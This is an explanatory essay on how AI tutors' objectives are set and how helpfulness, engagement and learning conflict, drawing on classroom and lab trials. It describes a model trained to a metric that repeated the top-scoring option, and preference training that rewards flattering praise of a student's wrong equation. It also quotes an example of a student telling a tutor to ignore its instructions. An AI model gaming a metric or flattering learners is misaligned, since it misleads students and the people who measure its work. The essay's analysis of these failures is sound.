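# The objectives of AI tutors: how helpfulness, engagement and student welfare conflict

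## What an AI tutor is told to pursue, and where that is decided

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one student at a time by responding to what the student answers or writes. Such programs are older than today's chatbots, and for years they were slow and expensive to build. Experts wrote every hint, piece of subject knowledge and feedback rule by hand (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*). Now a developer can make a fluent tutor by giving a general-purpose chatbot a single set of instructions.

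In both cases, somebody has to decide the program's objective, meaning what it should bring about. The objective might be right answers on tonight's homework, students who say they are satisfied, long sessions, renewed subscriptions, or a student who can do the algebra alone next month. A tutor that produces more of one can produce less of another. For example, Adak and colleagues point out that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often holds it back and asks a question.

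### From hint software to prompted chatbots

Flexbook 2.0, a free system from the American non-profit CK-12 Foundation, is a good example of practice software that gives hints. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) describe its two loops in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*. The outer loop picks the next practice question to match the student's estimated ability. The inner loop runs within each question. If the student's first answer is wrong, the program shows one piece of help, such as a hint or keyword definitions, and asks for a second try. Ten correct answers complete the session. Human experts wrote all the help, usually three to seven items per question, so the program only chooses from a short list.

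A chatbot tutor has no such list. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write its own replies by training on huge amounts of text. The model can solve the whole problem, ask the student about the next step or tell them how well they are doing. Its behaviour therefore depends much more on the goals its makers give it.

Stanford SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?* sorts AI tutoring arrangements by how much human contact they involve. In the first, a human tutor leads and uses AI to prepare lessons. In the second, a student works with an AI tutor while a person oversees. In the third, the student works with the program alone. The choice of objective matters most in the third, because nobody else is there to notice when the student doesn't understand.

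### Four places where the objective is set

The company that trains the model chooses a training reward. A developer writes the model's instructions. A product team picks the metrics it wants to raise, and a school or family decides what to pay for. These are often different people, who may want different things.

A reward is a number that a training process computes for a system's behaviour and pushes the system to raise. In Flexbook, the number came from students' own results. Schmucker and colleagues used a bandit algorithm, which compares several options by how well each has worked so far and settles on the best. Using logs from one million students, they estimated how each of some 43,000 pieces of help affected students' second try at the same question, their performance on later questions and whether they finished the session. The help that did most for the second try was not always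 the help that did most for later questions, so the choice of outcome can change which hint a student sees, even with the same students and the same stock of hints. They let the algorithm pick a suitable outcome for each question, and in a trial covering 166,000 live sessions this worked better than choosing help at random.

Chatbot developers often use preference training, in which the reward comes from people's judgements of which of two replies is better, or of how good a reply is. *LearnLM* (2024) describes Google's version. Raters read conversations that each open with a different teaching instruction, and they label the model's possible replies by how well they follow it. Developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdict as a number. The tutor model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes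 replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The LearnLM team found this final stage much more effective than having the model imitate example dialogues.

An AI tutor's objective depends on the question its raters answer. Asking them which reply follows the teaching instruction produces a different tutor from asking which reply they like, and the second question can reward flattery. Checklist totals can also miss differences in teaching. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) includes two replies to a student's mistake that earn the same total on a list of teaching qualities but still differ as teaching, so it uses human comparisons of paired replies. Other designers use a model as the judge, as in *PEARL* (2026), where the model reads a whole tutoring dialogue and scores it for accuracy, teaching process, emotional support and whether the tutor gives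 away the answer.

After a model is trained, a developer writes its instructions before any student uses the tutor, and these normally take precedence over what the student types. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft of OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, gives an example. A developer tells the model that it is a maths tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student and must give hints, never the full solution. The student enters a word problem about the dimensions of a garden and tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve it. OpenAI's ideal reply offers to work through the problem together and asks how to turn the description into an equation, while its non-ideal reply starts solving the problem.

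Teachers and developers who spoke to the LearnLM team wanted this firmness. The team also expected most education companies to keep setting behaviour through instructions, because retraining a model for each product costs too much and the underlying models improve too quickly. The weakness of this approach is that instructions work against behaviour learned in training. In 2024, the team observed that developers had tuned existing chatbots to present information by default.

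ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, used instructions rather than new training to make the model act as a tutor. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote these instructions with teachers and other experts. It accepted some inconsistent behaviour so that it could revise them quickly, and planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later. Students could switch the mode off mid-conversation.

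Written rules can also shape the reward. OpenAI intended its Model Spec to guide the people who rate replies for training, and Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that the document has a crucial role in training. Neither company claims that its models match its document perfectly, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models do not yet fully reflect the text.

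Product figures shape a tutor when a team uses them to choose which version to keep. Suppose a team tries two versions of its tutoring instructions on two groups of students and keeps the one that brings more of them back the next week. The team has selected for return visits, whatever it wrote in the instructions about understanding. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects those it really helps to subscribe. OpenAI is describing its own aims here and gives no data. Its reasoning is plausible, since people do go back to useful things, but a student may also come back to a homework tool because she still can't do the homework without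 it.

Buyers set the objective by deciding what counts as an acceptable product. England's Department for Education sets out its expectations in its product safety standards for schools, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026. It expects products to start with hints or partial steps and to show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. It rules out flattery and designs that prolong use to increase engagement or revenue. Suppliers should report to teachers how long each learner uses the product and how often learners ask it to do their thinking for them. The department also wants some friction, or a teacher's approval, before a learner can move from a coaching mode to one that gives solutions more freely. Study mode would not have met that expectation at launch, because any student could turn it off, though OpenAI built it with college students in mind.

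A family buying a subscription has only the product's description to go on, and may expect too much from the word "tutor". In a 2026 synthesis that Stanford SCALE cites, Susanna Loeb and Carly Robinson report that tutoring produces average achievement gains of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among students). The strongest evidence in the synthesis concerns live teaching by people. SCALE concludes that AI-led tutors may offer useful extra practice, but that this evidence doesn't apply to them just because they also reply one to one.

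All four decisions can conflict within a single product. For example, a school asks for hints before answers, and the developer writes that into the instructions. But the model tends, from its training, to explain everything at once, and the developer's managers track weekly return visits.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Server logs don't show directly whether a student has understood something, so people use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want. For example, they use a thumbs-up as a proxy for understanding, or a rater's label as a proxy for good teaching. Research on tutors uses proxies too. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while only 34 measured any later outcome for a learner or a task.

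A proxy that works well for monitoring a system can work badly as a target for it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, students may give thumbs-ups mostly to clear explanations when a tutor isn't trained to earn them. Once it is, training will also reinforce whatever else earns them.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, found something similar with a measure of teaching quality. They had a chatbot plan five learning activities from a short description of a student, making five choices for each activity, such as how much support to give. Their metric scored each choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the student, then averaged all 25 scores. From 2,000 cases, they took the 30 lowest-scoring and trained a second, openly available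 model to make the highest-scoring choices. Then 31 trained educators rated the plans from 1 to 5, without knowing which had changed. On those 30 cases, the metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Their ratings of eight unaltered plans barely changed.

This happened because the metric scored each activity separately, against a description of the student that never changed. Suppose that for some beginner "practice" earns 0.6 and "explanation" 0.4 (invented numbers). Two explanations followed by three rounds of practice average 0.52, while five rounds of practice average 0.6. Repeating the highest-scoring activity always gives the highest average, and the trained model did this in every case tested. On one of the five choices, it gave 200 new learners the same option. The score for that choice dropped from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other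 four raised the overall average and hid the loss.

It is less certain how much of the fall in ratings came from the repetition. The trained model also described its activities in stock phrases that ignored the individual student, and the educators may have lowered their ratings for that. They never rated the second model's plans from before its training, and no students took part. Even before training, educators had rated the cases that scored worst and best on the metric about equally, so the metric was never shown to be a good measure of what they valued. The experiment is therefore better evidence that optimizing for a metric can do damage than that a sound metric becomes unreliable when optimized.

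### One student, three replies

Suppose a fifteen-year-old is working on OpenAI's garden problem the evening before an algebra test. She calls the width w, writes w + (w + 3) = 40 and gets w = 18.5. She pastes in her attempt and asks for the solution. Her mistake was to add the two sides instead of multiplying them to get the area. The right equation is w(w + 3) = 40, or w² + 3w − 40 = 0, which factors into (w − 5)(w + 8) = 0. A width can't be negative, so the garden is 5 metres by 8.

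The tutor could give her the full answer, with the working above. It could guide her by asking what the area would be if the garden were 18.5 metres by 21.5. The answer is nearly 400 square metres, and she may well notice that this is ten times too much. Or it could warmly tell her that turning words into an equation is the hard part and that she has done it beautifully, without mentioning that the equation is wrong.

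The scores below are illustrative. No study produced them.

| Reply | Request met (0 to 10) | Chance of a thumbs-up | Minutes spent | Chance of solving a similar problem alone tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 80% | 2 | 40% |
| Guiding question | 4 | 45% | 12 | 60% |
| Warm praise | 1 | 65% | 7 | 25% |

Each column ranks the replies differently, even where two columns share a winner. The full answer ranks first on her request and on the likely thumbs-up rating, and the guiding question ranks first on minutes spent and on tomorrow's test. The lower rankings matter because preference training also learns from comparisons between replies that are not the best. A rater who goes by the thumbs-up column and sees only the guiding question and the praise will pick the praise, which teaches the model to applaud a mistake. Unlike tomorrow's test, minutes spent ranks the praise above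 the full answer, because a student who trusts a wrong equation stays busy with it.

The numbers are debatable. A tired student might close the window when asked the guiding question, which would then score badly in every column, and a student who reads worked solutions carefully might learn more from the full answer than the 40% figure indicates.

Helpfulness is how well the tutor serves a student's goals, such as getting a solution, finishing a worksheet tonight or passing a test tomorrow. Engagement is how much she uses the tutor and how hard she thinks while using it, though logs record only how much she uses it. Her welfare is how well things go for her overall, including what she learns, whether she can manage without the tutor, her mood, and whether she gets to bed at a reasonable hour.

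## Doing well with help and learning: two different outcomes

The fifteen-year-old with the garden problem can hand in a correct solution tonight and still fail the same kind of question tomorrow. Performance is how well a student does while help is available or just after it. Learning is a lasting change in what the student can do without help, which shows on later or altered tasks. The psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork set out this distinction in a 2015 review and warned that performance during practice can be a very misleading sign of learning.

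Researchers can check whether students have learned something by testing them without help, after a delay, or on different problems. Few trials of AI tutors do all three. If students take a test alone, ten minutes after practice, on near copies of the practice problems, their results show whether they can now work without the tutor, but not whether they will remember the method next month or recognise a new problem that calls for it. Researchers call a test of that last ability a transfer test.

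### Why slower practice can be better practice

Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve what people remember later. Mixing different kinds of problem is one example. If the student does ten area problems in a row, by the third she is multiplying the two sides because that is what she did in the last problem, and she gets nearly everything right. If her worksheet mixes area and perimeter problems, she has to decide each time which kind she is looking at, so she takes longer and makes more mistakes. But she got that decision wrong in the garden problem, where she added the sides, and she doesn't practise it when every problem is about area.

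Spreading practice over several days has a similar effect. After three days, a student has forgotten part of how to factor an equation and has to recall it, which strengthens her memory more than rereading the method would. If she practises twice in one evening, she still remembers the method the second time and has little to recall. Similarly, LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that varied and unpredictable training prepares people for new situations better than repetitive, highly structured practice.

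A difficulty is only desirable if the student can overcome it. A student who doesn't know what w stands for gains nothing from staring at w² + 3w − 40 = 0 for twenty minutes, so the theory doesn't imply that a tutor should refuse help. It predicts that removing the effort from practice will raise scores during practice and may lower them afterwards. It also implies that rewarding a tutor for correct practice answers would push it towards setting ten area problems in a row.

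### The Turkish high-school experiment

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They describe the experiment in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a later version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025, with the same headline percentages.

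Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic at the board. The students then worked through practice problems, with or without AI. Finally, they sat an exam without books or laptops, in which every problem closely matched one they had practised. Practice and exam scores both counted towards their final grades, so students had a reason to get the practice answers right however they could.

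The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. They left honours classes out of the main analysis because the school doesn't fill those at random. One group practised with the textbook and their notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Base usually gave students the answer when they asked for it.

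The remaining group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window but had much longer instructions. It had to ask what the student had tried, give the least information that would help, and never provide the full solution, even if the student told it to ignore its rules. It could confirm whether an answer was right. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on responding to them.

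The figures below are the results converted to marks out of 100. Each AI group's figure is the average for the group without AI plus the researchers' estimate of the AI's effect.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base (plain chat) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with plain chat, and 127% higher with hints, than in the group without AI. On the exam, the plain-chat group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and the hint group scored about the same. The 17% estimate adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teachers and several other differences. A simple comparison of averages, which the researchers had committed to in advance, gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or about 11%. Plain chat lowered exam scores in both analyses, though the size of the loss is uncertain.

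Plain chat may have hurt students because GPT-4 taught them wrong methods, or because they copied its answers without thinking. To separate these explanations, Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time, and most of its errors were in the reasoning. Those reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores, but there was no evidence that they lowered scores on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they should have repeated the mistakes in the exam. Students also failed to catch arithmetic errors that most of them knew enough to spot.

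The students' messages also fit the copying explanation. In the first session, plain-chat students pasted in the question or asked for the answer in about two-thirds of their opening messages on a problem. By the fourth session, the most common opening message to GPT Tutor was an attempted answer.

GPT-4's errors also account for most of the gap between the 48% gain with plain chat and the 127% gain with hints. On problems that plain chat always got right, the researchers estimate that practice scores rose by about 36 marks with plain chat and 34 with hints. A more accurate model would probably have made plain chat look as good as the hint version during practice, but the same estimates don't suggest that it would have closed the gap on the exam.

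The hint group scored an estimated 0.4 marks lower on the exam than the textbook group, with a standard error of 1.3. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from 3 marks worse to 2 marks better. The average loss with plain chat, 5.4 marks, is well outside that range, so hints, together with the teachers' material, prevented most or all of the harm. But although the tutor with hints more than doubled practice scores, it produced no detectable gain when students worked alone.

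A gain of 2 marks would be about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the average gain that Loeb and Robinson report for tutoring. The comparison is a little unfair, because tutoring programmes usually last much longer than one practice period before an exam. The exam also took place in the same session as the practice. If hints made students work harder in a way that helped only days later, as desirable difficulties often do, this experiment would have missed the benefit.

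Students who used the AI misjudged how well they had done. Those with plain chat did worse than the textbook group but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with hints wrongly thought they had done better on the exam and rated the practice as more useful, though they didn't report learning significantly more from the session as a whole. Both AI groups were also willing to give up more exam time for the AI's help than the textbook group was, about two minutes more with plain chat and nearly four with hints. Other researchers have found a similar mismatch between how much students feel they learn in lectures and how much they actually learn. A company that tracked only practice scores, messages and satisfaction would have concluded that GPT Tutor taught maths very well.

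### Better programs, no better understanding

Programming is a useful second case because a chatbot can often write the whole assignment. At the Technical University of Munich, Patrick Bassner and colleagues gave 275 students a programming task. One group had Iris, an AI tutor that gave hints but not full solutions. Another had unrestricted ChatGPT, and a third had only ordinary web resources. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports that both AI groups scored significantly higher on the exercises than the group without AI, but neither showed better understanding of the concepts or of the code.

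Students with AI also felt less frustrated and found the task less mentally demanding. Only Iris raised their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the work for its own sake. The university's summary also associates unrestricted use with "less learning", but the test result it reports doesn't support that, because it showed no significant difference. Taken at face value, the result is partly good news for both tools, since students understood about as much as they would have without AI and found the work easier.

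In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found an actual loss. They recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had an assistant beside the editor, based on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

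Anthropic, which supported the experiment through its fellowship programme, says in its summary that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, slightly less than the summary gives. The effect is large, at around 0.74 standard deviations, but a sample of 52 makes that estimate quite uncertain. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The time saving was small because several people spent a long time deciding what to ask.

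The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to find errors. If so, the errors were a desirable difficulty. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary how many errors people met. The people without AI also said they had learned more, so the programmers in this study had a better sense of the difference than the students in Turkey did.

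Using AI didn't always go with a low score. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

- Four people had the assistant write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz.
- Four others asked it again and again to fix or check their code. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%.
- Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average without AI.
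- Two had the assistant write the code, then asked questions until they understood it. They scored 86%.

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. The programmers who asked about concepts might have done well anyway. Still, the same assistant, with the same instructions, supported all of these ways of working, so the user's goal matters as well as the designer's intent.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. This could happen in any trial outside a classroom, and if it goes unnoticed, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect of AI shrinks. Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

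Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz minutes after the task may not predict longer-term skill. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) adds a later test. It compares 29 people who programmed with ChatGPT to 26 who worked without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ChatGPT group averaged 0.89 on the tasks and the other group averaged 0.69. The ChatGPT group did worse on a memory test at the end of the session, scoring 0.41 against 0.53. Two days later the scores were 0.39 and 0.52, and 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with one person in the other group. The gap hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less during the session rather than forgotten faster afterward.

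### Trials in which students learned more

AI help can also support learning, even when the tool isn't a tutor with strict rules. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave some undergraduates ordinary AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote a timed essay about it. Others did the same work without AI. Everyone then took tests without help, immediately and a week later. The students who had used AI did better on both tests, though their advantage was smaller after a week. The gains lasted among those who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

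This seems to contradict the result in Turkey, where plain chat did harm. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI replaced a different part of the work in each study. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. Their tests covered the topic, so the students had shifted their effort towards what was tested. In Turkey, the exam tested problem-solving, which was the part students handed to GPT Base. If this explanation is right, we can judge an AI tutor's effect on learning only after specifying what the student is supposed to learn. An essay-writing tool that helped students learn history might still leave them worse at writing essays.

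Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also report a gain in learning, and they report that tutoring didn't displace reading. Their 334 university students prepared for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after reading on their own, and some could use it freely. Making students read first is a mild version of the friction that England's Department for Education asks for.

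The trial that supporters of AI tutoring probably cite most comes from a physics course at Harvard. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) designed an AI tutor around research on teaching and compared it with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems in the room instead of only listening. This was a demanding comparison because active learning is a well-regarded way to teach. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that students learned more with the tutor, and *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* reports that they did so in less time and felt more engaged and motivated. The trial supports the claim that a carefully designed AI lesson can beat a good class. But because it compared two complete ways of teaching a lesson, it can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from the materials,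 the pace or studying alone.

Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues designed their experiment to separate parts of a tutor in this way. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised fractions for one 50-minute lesson. Some used conventional practice software, which showed a worked example after a mistake. Others used the same software with Numi, an AI tutor that responded to the student's own work and went through the mistake step by step. In each group, half the students who made a mistake then had to answer three questions on the same skill correctly in a row before moving on. Everyone took a 15-minute test a week later.

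Students who had both Numi and the three-in-a-row rule scored about 3 percentage points higher than students with conventional software. Students with Numi alone did not score highest. Those with both also spent more time on each question than any other group and were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. This fits the idea that slower practice can be more effective. Students can easily skim a worked example, but skimming is harder when a tutor asks about each step and a rule then requires more correct answers.

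The gain was small, though, and came mainly on the easiest questions, which most resembled the practice. There was no advantage on harder problems. Oreopoulos reports only "hints" of a positive value, and the paper had not yet been peer reviewed at the time of the report. One lesson is very little teaching, so a small effect after a week doesn't rule out a larger one after a term.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested Google's LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools, on a maths platform that schools already used. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, this was a pre-written hint about their specific mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform chose at random for each session whether a human tutor wrote the messages alone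 or checked messages that LearnLM had drafted.

The team instructed LearnLM to ask short questions that would lead the student to find the mistake, without revealing the answer. They also gave it the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. In supervised sessions, an experienced teacher could approve, edit or replace each draft before the student saw it. The teachers approved about three-quarters of the 3,617 drafts unchanged.

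When students retried the same question immediately after getting help, they got it right 65.4% of the time after a pre-written hint, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 93.0% after a supervised chat with LearnLM. On the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the previous one, the figures were 56.2%, 60.7% and 66.2%. The human tutors' lead over the hints fell from about 26 percentage points to less than 5. Most of the tutors' advantage was in performance, meaning success on a question they had just discussed with the student, and it did not carry over to the next topic.

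LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points on the new topic, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so a small disadvantage is also possible. The team calculated a 93.6% probability that the supervised LearnLM sessions were better. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, and the companies that ran the trial also make the products.

### Which comparisons the designs allow

The trials differ in too many ways to rank the tutors by their results. For each trial whose tests can be dated, the table shows what the AI did, what the researchers compared it with and when students worked alone.

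| Trial | What the AI did | Comparison | Test without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chat that followed the student's instructions, or hints only | Textbook and notes | Same session, similar problems |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answered questions or wrote all the code | Coding without AI | Minutes later |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | ChatGPT's usual help | Coding without AI | Same session and two days later |
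| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary AI tools | Study and writing without AI | Immediately and a week later |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Step-by-step help after a mistake | The same software without AI | A week later |
| LearnLM team and Eedi | Questions, with no answers given away | Human tutors and pre-written hints | The next topic |

Only the Turkish and Munich experiments compared a plain chatbot, a hint-giving tutor and a group without AI, so they are the best evidence on whether a tutor should hold back answers. Their results differ. In Turkey, students who had used the hint-giving tutor, GPT Tutor, scored 2.8 marks out of 100 higher on the exam than students who had used the plain chatbot, in a simple comparison of averages. In Munich, students reached a similar understanding with either kind of AI. The Turkish result doesn't show the effect of the rule against giving answers alone,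 because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' solutions and advice. An experiment could test the rule by giving the teachers' material to both versions and forbidding answers in only one.

Whether an AI tutor counts as a success depends partly on what it is compared with. Beating a textbook is easier than beating a good class or an expert human tutor, so an AI tutor that matches the human tutors in the Eedi trial could be more useful than one that beats a page of notes. A school with no tutors may care most about the comparison with hints, where the supervised LearnLM sessions were 10 points ahead on the next topic. A school that already employs tutors would want to know whether LearnLM lets them help more students at once. Most of the tutors in the trial said it did, but the trial didn't measure this rigorously.

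Supervision also makes the Eedi result less informative for a family whose child uses a chatbot alone. The Eedi tutors checked every message before students read it. In Turkey, a teacher and a staff member watched the room to keep students off other websites, but nobody checked GPT-4's messages first. The Eedi tutors most often changed a message because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood or lost patience. One tutor described children who had the right answer and just wanted to leave. Without a person to step in, some of those students might have given up. The trial didn't measure how many would have, because LearnLM never worked alone.

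The timing of the test seems to matter little, at least over a few days. The programmers who used ChatGPT were behind at the end of the session and by almost the same amount two days later. Contractor and Reyes's students were ahead at once and still ahead after a week. In both cases, a same-day test without help correctly showed whether people would be ahead or behind later, while the quality of the work they did with ChatGPT suggested the opposite. A developer who can't wait a week for results would therefore learn a good deal by switching the tutor off and asking the student to try another problem. None of these trials followed students for a whole school year, so they don't show whether such small losses and gains add up, level off or disappear as students get used to working with AI.

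## What it means for a tutor to be helpful

In the Turkish experiment, GPT Base did what students asked, while GPT Tutor refused some requests. Developers of either tool could call it helpful, because "helpful" can mean serving a student's request, the immediate aim behind it, or a longer-term aim that the student may not mention.

The fifteen-year-old asked for the solution to the garden problem, and the tutor can meet that request by writing out the full working. Her immediate aim is to finish the homework. If five more area problems follow on the worksheet, the solution gets her through only one of the six. A single sentence telling her that area is width times length, and that she added them, might get her through them all. Her longer-term aim is to solve such problems without help. For that, she would probably do better to find the mistake herself, with the help of a guiding question,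 and then set up the next equation alone.

Small details of her situation can change which reply is best. If it is eleven at night and this is the last problem, the full solution meets both her request and her immediate aim, while a guiding question would meet neither. If she had asked where she went wrong, the sentence about area would answer her question, help her make progress on the homework and teach her something.

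The tutor usually has to guess at the student's longer-term aim. She pasted in her own attempt, which suggests that she wants to know what is wrong with it. A student who pastes in only the question gives no such sign. Another student might meet the same quadratic while writing up a physics experiment and reasonably want only the number. Even when the tutor's guess is good, whether it may act on that guess against her stated wish depends on who may judge her welfare.

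### The assistance dilemma

Long before chatbots, designers of tutoring software had to decide how much help to give. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven reviewed experiments with Cognitive Tutors, practice programs that check each step of a student's solution and offer hints on request. They asked how a program should balance giving help against withholding it so that students learn the most, a question they called the assistance dilemma and considered an open problem in the science of teaching.

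*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes a trade-off in which giving help secures accuracy and saves time, while withholding it forces students to produce their own solutions from what they already know. Students who are given the next step lose the practice of finding it, but without it they may spend twenty minutes guessing, or give up. Tutors can also withhold help clumsily. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that making students repeat steps they have already done hurts learning.

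Neither policy is always right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a student gains 10 points of learning if she finds the next step herself and 4 if she reads it, but loses 2 through wasted time and lower confidence if she tries and fails. If she has an 80% chance of finding it, withholding it gives her 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points on average, compared with 4 if she is told. If her chance is 20%, withholding it gives her only 0.4 points on average, so the tutor should tell her. The two policies are equally good at 50%.

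A hint changes the sum by changing her chance of success. If a good question raises a weak student's chance from 20% to 60%, asking it is worth 5.2 points, which beats both telling her and leaving her alone. (This assumes that she learns as much from a step she found with a hint as from one she found unaided, which is generous.)

The main difficulty is that the tutor doesn't know whether her chance is 20% or 80%. Educators have often argued about how much help to give as though one policy had to be right, with supporters of direct instruction wanting more and supporters of discovery learning wanting less. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* proposes that researchers settle the question by measurement. They would identify the ways in which help can vary, then find the best level for a particular teaching goal and for what the student already knows.

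Chatbots give answers by default, and Macina and colleagues offer two reasons why. First, the text that models learn from leans heavily towards questions followed directly by answers. Second, raters in preference training usually judge one reply at a time, so they can't credit a question that helps the student three messages later. A tutor that holds back the answer therefore seems unhelpful to them.

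### Clicking through to the answer

Withholding answers also changes how students behave. A Cognitive Tutor typically gives its hints in order, starting with a general reminder and ending with the answer to the step, which researchers call the bottom-out hint. A student who clicks through the hints quickly can get the answer without reading the earlier ones.

Ryan Baker and colleagues (2004) called this "gaming the system". They meant getting right answers and moving through the lessons by exploiting regularities in the program's feedback and help. Another way to do it is to type in one number after another until the program accepts one. They observed classes that used a Cognitive Tutor and found that students who often gamed scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after allowing for the students' prior knowledge. No other off-task behaviour they recorded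 was nearly as strongly linked to poor learning.

The study was observational, so it couldn't show that gaming caused the low scores. Its analysis suggested that students might game because they felt helpless or mainly wanted to get through the work, more than because the material bored them. A student who feels helpless may also learn less for other reasons. Someone who clicks straight to the last hint may want an example to study. Her log looks the same as a gaming student's for the first three seconds, and only what she does in the next minute distinguishes them.

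Researchers could study all this because tutoring programs track students' actions in detail and allow controlled experiments in ordinary classrooms, as Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues explain in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems*. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one needs help.) By 2005, hundreds of schools used Cognitive Tutors that paused before showing the last hint to encourage students to think first, but researchers who tested such delays at the time knew of no earlier study of whether they improved learning.

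Typing "idk" to a chatbot works like pressing a hint button. A student can type it after every question until the questions become so narrow that she has nothing left to work out. A tutor can follow strict instructions never to give the solution and still end up asking her only to divide 40 by 8.

### When the full solution teaches more

Students who are new to a topic often learn more efficiently by studying complete solutions than by solving the problems themselves, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. The rule "never give the answer" is appealing because anyone can check it by reading the conversation, but it would prevent a tutor from showing these students complete solutions.

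In algebra experiments that John Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985, students who studied worked solutions needed much less practice time than students who solved the same problems. They then solved new problems faster and with fewer errors, but only when those problems had the same structure as the ones they had studied. The experiments therefore show a benefit on near copies, which the Turkish exam also measured, but they don't show that examples help students recognise an unfamiliar problem.

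The usual explanation for why worked examples help is that beginners have limited attention. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* reports that worked examples demand less of it than solving problems does, and that many studies have found benefits, particularly for students with little prior knowledge. A student who has never turned a word problem about a garden into an equation has to keep track of the width, the length, the area and what she is asked to find, while guessing what to do next. If she has the solution in front of her, she can concentrate on why each line follows from the one before.

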